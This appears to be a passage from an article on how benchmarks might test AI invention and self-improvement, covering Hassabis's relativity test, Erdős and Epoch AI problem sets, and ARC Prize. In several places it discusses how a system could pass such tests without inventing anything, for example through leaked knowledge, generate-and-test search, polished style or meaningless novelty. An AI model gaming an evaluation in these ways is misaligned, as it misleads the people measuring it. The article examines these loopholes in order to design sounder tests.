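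| ARC Prize's next benchmark | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the scoring rule |

Hassabis's test is attractive because it concerns a real discovery. For instance, a tester might train a model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it can reach general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. One misdated book or later editor's footnote could reveal the theory. The question could too, since asking how gravity might bend space supplies the central concept. If the model proposes a thousand theories and the tester picks the one that resembles Einstein's, the tester has recognised the good idea, so the model should have to choose its best theory itself.

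The test could also fail a system that can invent. Modern models normally learn from much more text than exists from before 1911, so a model limited to that text might be weaker. It might also produce a good theory that nobody has thought of, which would not match the expected answer.

Sets of open problems avoid the need for a known answer, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that Bloom had listed them as open only because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, which is useful but isn't invention. Epoch AI's 68 problems are much better known, and the models tested on them work without internet access. However, the models have an offline library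 of 476,000 mathematics papers, so they could still find a forgotten solution.

Another of Epoch AI's collections has a purpose-built program for each problem that checks answers. Epoch AI sells access to these programs and says OpenAI is the only buyer so far. With such a program, a developer can generate candidate answers and keep testing them until one passes. This could produce new mathematics, as AlphaGo's search produced new strategies, without the model ever having to judge an idea itself.

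A long research project comes closest to testing invention, provided the system may choose its own topic. The judges should read its work mixed with papers by people, without knowing which is which. That would be difficult at present because the writing can reveal its source. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A model could learn to write better, but it might then get a routine result past reviewers because of its style. Developers could also run a hundred projects and submit only the best, which would mean that they had done part of the judging themselves.

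Two rules would make such a test harder to pass without invention. The testers could keep a complete record of what the system read and every project it abandoned, which would help settle disputes like the one over the enzyme. They could also judge the work again after a year or two by whether other researchers had used it. This second check would take time, and researchers follow fashions, but a result that solves other people's problems is hard to fake with good prose.

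ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems that can then make further improvements, but it has not published a design. If the test scored only novelty, a system could pass by producing television static. If it also required the products to be learnable, a system could pass by producing an endless series of slightly harder puzzles that nobody wants to solve. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to decide which features are worth predicting, so their definition of open-endedness can't exclude such puzzles until someone specifies what is interesting.

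A test of self-improvement could still give the model a fixed goal. If ARC Prize asked a model to build a successor with a higher score on a known benchmark, the model could succeed by tuning settings and generating practice tasks, which is ordinary engineering. It would be better to choose the successor's tasks only after it was built, so that the model would have to decide for itself what counts as an improvement.
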